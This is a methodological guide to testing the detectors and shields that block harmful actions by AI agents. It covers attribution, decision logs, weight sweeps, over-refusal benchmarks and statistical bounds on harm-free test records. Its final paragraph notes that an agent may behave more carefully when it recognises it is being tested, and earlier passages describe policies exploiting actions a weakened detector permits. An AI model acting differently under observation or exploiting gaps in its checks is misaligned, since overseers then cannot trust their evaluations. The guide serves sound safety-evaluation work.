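Freezing one of two similar detectors may change nothing, because the other still blocks the same actions. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports the same effect among the internal parts of neural networks trained on a sorting task. Removing certain parts one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1%, but removing them all at once lowered it by 43.8%.

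Suppose detector X blocks 80 of 100 harmful test actions, detector Y blocks 60, and together they block 90. Removing only X lets 30 more harmful actions through, and removing only Y lets 10 more through. These two tests account for only 40 of the 90 blocked actions, because both detectors catch the other 50, which stay blocked when either one is removed.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the overlap between the detectors. Calculating it means adding the detectors in every order and averaging what each one contributes when it is added. If X comes first, it contributes 80 and Y adds 10. If Y comes first, it contributes 60 and X adds 30. X's average is 55 and Y's is 35, which together make 90. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case with three components in which removing one at a time produced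 scores of 0, 8 and 0, while the reference values were 3, 11 and 0.

The Shapley value does not show which detectors a team can safely drop. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this for two identical components, either of which can do the whole job alone. Each receives a value of one half, although removing just one would change nothing. Testers therefore also need to measure what happens when they remove detectors one at a time and in groups.

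Three detectors give only eight combinations to run, but ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Instead of running every combination, testers can sample random orders, or first treat all the detectors for one harm as a single unit. They should calculate separate values for each harm and for task success. A detector with many false alarms will have a negative value for task success.

### Which detector decided?

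Removal tests cover situations that testers choose, whereas a log of the agent's decisions covers ordinary use. For each decision, the log should record the available actions, their task values and harm scores, the action the agent proposed, and the action it took. The team can then recalculate each decision with one detector removed at a time and count how often the outcome changes.

Several detectors can each be decisive for the same decision. In the disk example, removing the data-loss detector would lead the agent to delete the backups, and removing the privacy detector would lead it to move the logs. Counting only the detector that blocked the most useful action would miss the privacy detector's effect. These recalculations are reliable for only one step, because a different action would have led to different situations afterwards.

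*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) describes this kind of logging for agents that defend a simulated computer network and have separate budgets for downtime, firewall changes and responses to false alarms. When the shield replaces an action, the log stores the action taken with its recalculated costs, and the system tracks how often the shield intervenes. A team checking the detectors would also want the rejected proposal logged, because an agent that keeps proposing harmful actions depends on the shield to block them.

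When a system adds up task value and penalties, the log can also show why one action beat another. This is called reward decomposition. With penalties of weight 5, moving the logs (C) scores 1.25 less than deleting temporary files (B), and the difference breaks down as

+2 (task) − 0.25 (data loss) − 3.25 (privacy) + 0.25 (disruption) = −1.25.

C would have won without the privacy term. Silva's shield ranks actions by a similar sum, which adds predicted security risk, each of the three costs times its multiplier, and a penalty for threatening a budget. Breaking a total into its terms shows exactly how it was calculated but not whether the scores are right. Silva hand-set the numbers for how an intrusion spreads and recommends recalibrating them for other networks.

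### Sweeping the weights

The tests so far cover one setting. To compare it with others, a team can vary a weight, threshold or limit and plot task success against each harm, as Spoor and colleagues did for robots.

The plot should include every harm, because reducing one can increase another. Suppose the weights in the disk example are 5 for data loss, 2 for privacy and 5 for disruption, and the agent deletes the backups. Raising the data-loss weight to 10 stops that, but the agent now moves the logs to an outside service. A plot of data loss alone would show an improvement and miss the added harm to privacy.

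Results may change abruptly as a weight varies. *IncentRL* (2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between an action that earns a reward of 1 but goes against a stated preference and one that earns nothing but respects it. When the preference's weight passes 0.721, the agent switches to the second action and its reward drops straight from 1 to 0. A sweep at weights of 0.5 and 1 would not locate the switch, so testers should add more points wherever the results change abruptly.

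A sweep can also show where a stricter setting stops helping. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) raised the required level of one reward while a language model generated text. Responses scored higher on that reward and lower on the other, but the gains levelled off at higher settings.

The plot has to show harm that actually occurred, not harm the detector predicted. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, raising their multiplier never raises the average predicted harm of the next action. They add that actual harm may not fall, because different actions lead to different situations.

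Detecting small differences between settings takes many runs. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a conservative statistical test identified the best of three actions in 97.9% of trials with 128 runs per action when the margin was 40 percentage points. When the margin was 6 points, it succeeded in fewer than 0.1% of trials, even with 512 runs per action. Two neighbouring points on a trade-off curve may therefore be indistinguishable.

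### Matched pairs of harmless and harmful requests

A team can lower every harm score by making the agent refuse more, so the team has to test over-blocking separately. The most informative test uses pairs of requests that differ only in whether they are harmful, such as deleting a folder that has a verified copy and deleting one that has none. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) builds its pairs around a shared subject. A detector that blocks both requests is probably reacting to the subject or the wording, while one that allows both has missed the harm. The pairs test only the distinctions their writers thought of.

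Public benchmarks provide ready-made test requests. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that a cautious model might refuse. If a detector blocks 10 of them, the measured rate is 4%, but the true rate for similar prompts could be from about 2% to 7%. *AOR-Bench* (June 2026) tests spoken requests that only seem harmful. Gemini 3 Flash Preview refused 55.9% of them on average, with rates from 42% for shows to 64% for cooking. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 48.0%, so newer generations do not necessarily over-block less.

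*AOR-Bench* also combines the two kinds of error into one score:

2 · T · (1 − O) / (T + 1 − O),

where T is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and O is the share of harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0. But a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 56% of harmless ones gets the same score, 0.60, as one that refuses 44% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. A team that cares more about one error should keep the two rates apart.

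Tests of harmful requests need the same care. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined results from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests, as of June 2026. Models passed only 67% of the items in HarmBench, but 92% to 94% in the easier sets. Scores that high leave little room to tell good models apart. A quarter of the HarmBench items concern copyright, so its score also combines quite different harms.

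Refusals also vary in how unhelpful they are to the user. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades them from 1, a direct answer, to 5, where the model refuses even safe related requests or ends the conversation. For an agent, a similar scale could run from proposing a safer action to abandoning the job. Scoring every refusal as harmless hides how unhelpful each one is. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that frequent refusals contributed to the Claude models' low harm scores, and recommends reading harm scores alongside refusal rates. Ling and colleagues likewise leave cases where the agent does nothing out of the violation rate and report them separately.

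### Actions the agent does not choose

Detectors also need testing on actions the agent does not currently choose. Balogh's supervising network was almost perfect on the learner's own behaviour but had an error of 13% to 27% overall. Ordinary records cannot show such a gap, because they contain outcomes only for actions the agent took. The cost predictor of Kwon and colleagues has this limitation. It learned from the costs of recorded actions, but the agent uses it to compare all available actions.

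Testing unchosen actions can also give earlier warning. In another of Balogh's experiments, false reassurance made up 40% to 55% of a detector's training signal. The detector began to permit harmful actions after 11 to 27 updates, but the agent's rate of wrong choices did not pass one in a thousand until 129 to 535 updates later, when its policy had found the newly permitted actions. During that interval, a test of the agent's behaviour would have shown almost nothing wrong.

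In a small world, testers can check every combination of situation and action. Balogh compared the detector's verdicts with the correct ones for all 847 combinations in the test worlds. In a larger system, testers can take situations from the log and add actions proposed by older versions of the agent, by other agents and by people. They can also train an agent to find the most rewarding actions that the detectors permit, since a more capable agent would probably find those too. To see how many blocked actions were false alarms, they can try a random sample of them in the sandbox. These methods don't cover actions that no person or agent proposed.

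### How little a clean record proves

If an agent causes harm at a true rate of p per test, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, approximately 3/n. No harm in 486 independent episodes is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6%.

That limit does not apply to Balogh's 486 runs because they covered a complete set of starting situations with each of three networks, rather than a random sample. The runs give no statistical limit for any other world.

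In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many harm-free tests it takes to rule out a given rate of harm with 95% confidence.

| Rate to rule out | Harm-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

A single harm during the test raises these numbers by nearly 60%. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an agent that takes a million actions would still cause about 100 harms. Silva's safest agents exceeded their downtime budget in about two of 600 episodes (0.3%). Even if the episodes were independent, the true rate could be about 1%. Silva describes the result as strong evidence within the benchmark but not a guarantee.

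Test cases written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Suppose testers write 25 variations on each of 20 templates, for a total of 500 cases. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ = 0.1, the 500 cases are equivalent to about 147 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.6% to about 2%.

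The limit also applies only to situations like those tested. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts had an average textual similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.06 to the real queries. This comparison does not measure how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks, for which no large public collection exists.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a rate of 0% published without a number of tests or a rounding rule does not establish that no harm occurred. Developers also count differently. In that comparison, Anthropic counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while OpenAI counts repeated attempts at a single task.

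### Testing rare harms more cheaply

Most random tests for a rare harm are wasted on situations where it could hardly occur. Suppose 1% of an agent's jobs involve files that have no copy. If 299 tests on such jobs produce no harm, the harm rate among them is below 1% with 95% confidence. These jobs therefore add less than 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, to the overall rate. Random testing would need 29,956 harm-free jobs to establish the same overall limit. Using fewer tests works only if the team knows how common the risky jobs are, and the team still has to check that the other 99% are as safe as they seem.

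If harms do occur in such a test, the team can correct for having chosen risky cases. When a type of case is 100 times as common in the test as in real use, each harm in it counts as one hundredth of a harm. This method, called importance sampling, becomes unreliable if the test omits or hardly includes a type of case that causes much of the real harm.

Multilevel splitting divides a rare accident into stages. For example, the agent might have to find the backups, misread their purpose, propose deleting them, and get past the detector. If each of these four stages has a 10% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the accident happens once in 10,000 runs. Testers can save the runs that reach one stage and restart from there many times, so a few hundred runs per stage are enough for a rough estimate. The restarted runs have to represent all the ways of reaching that stage. *Clean Sheets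 and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that safety certificates for multi-step tasks hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, and that changing those assumptions can substantially change the result.

A skilled attacker can provide more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against the acceptable system as against the unsafe one. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to provide as much evidence as that failure when distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. The whole campaign counts as one test, however many prompts the attacker tries. If it would break an acceptable system 85% of the time instead of 10%, its failure would favour the acceptable system by a factor of only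 1.5.

The team must therefore know how often the campaign succeeds against a system that is known to be unsafe. The removal tests provide such a system, because the testers can freeze the data-loss detector at 0 and see whether the attackers can destroy any files. The campaign may still be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests if the agent recognises that it is being tested and behaves more carefully than it would in use.
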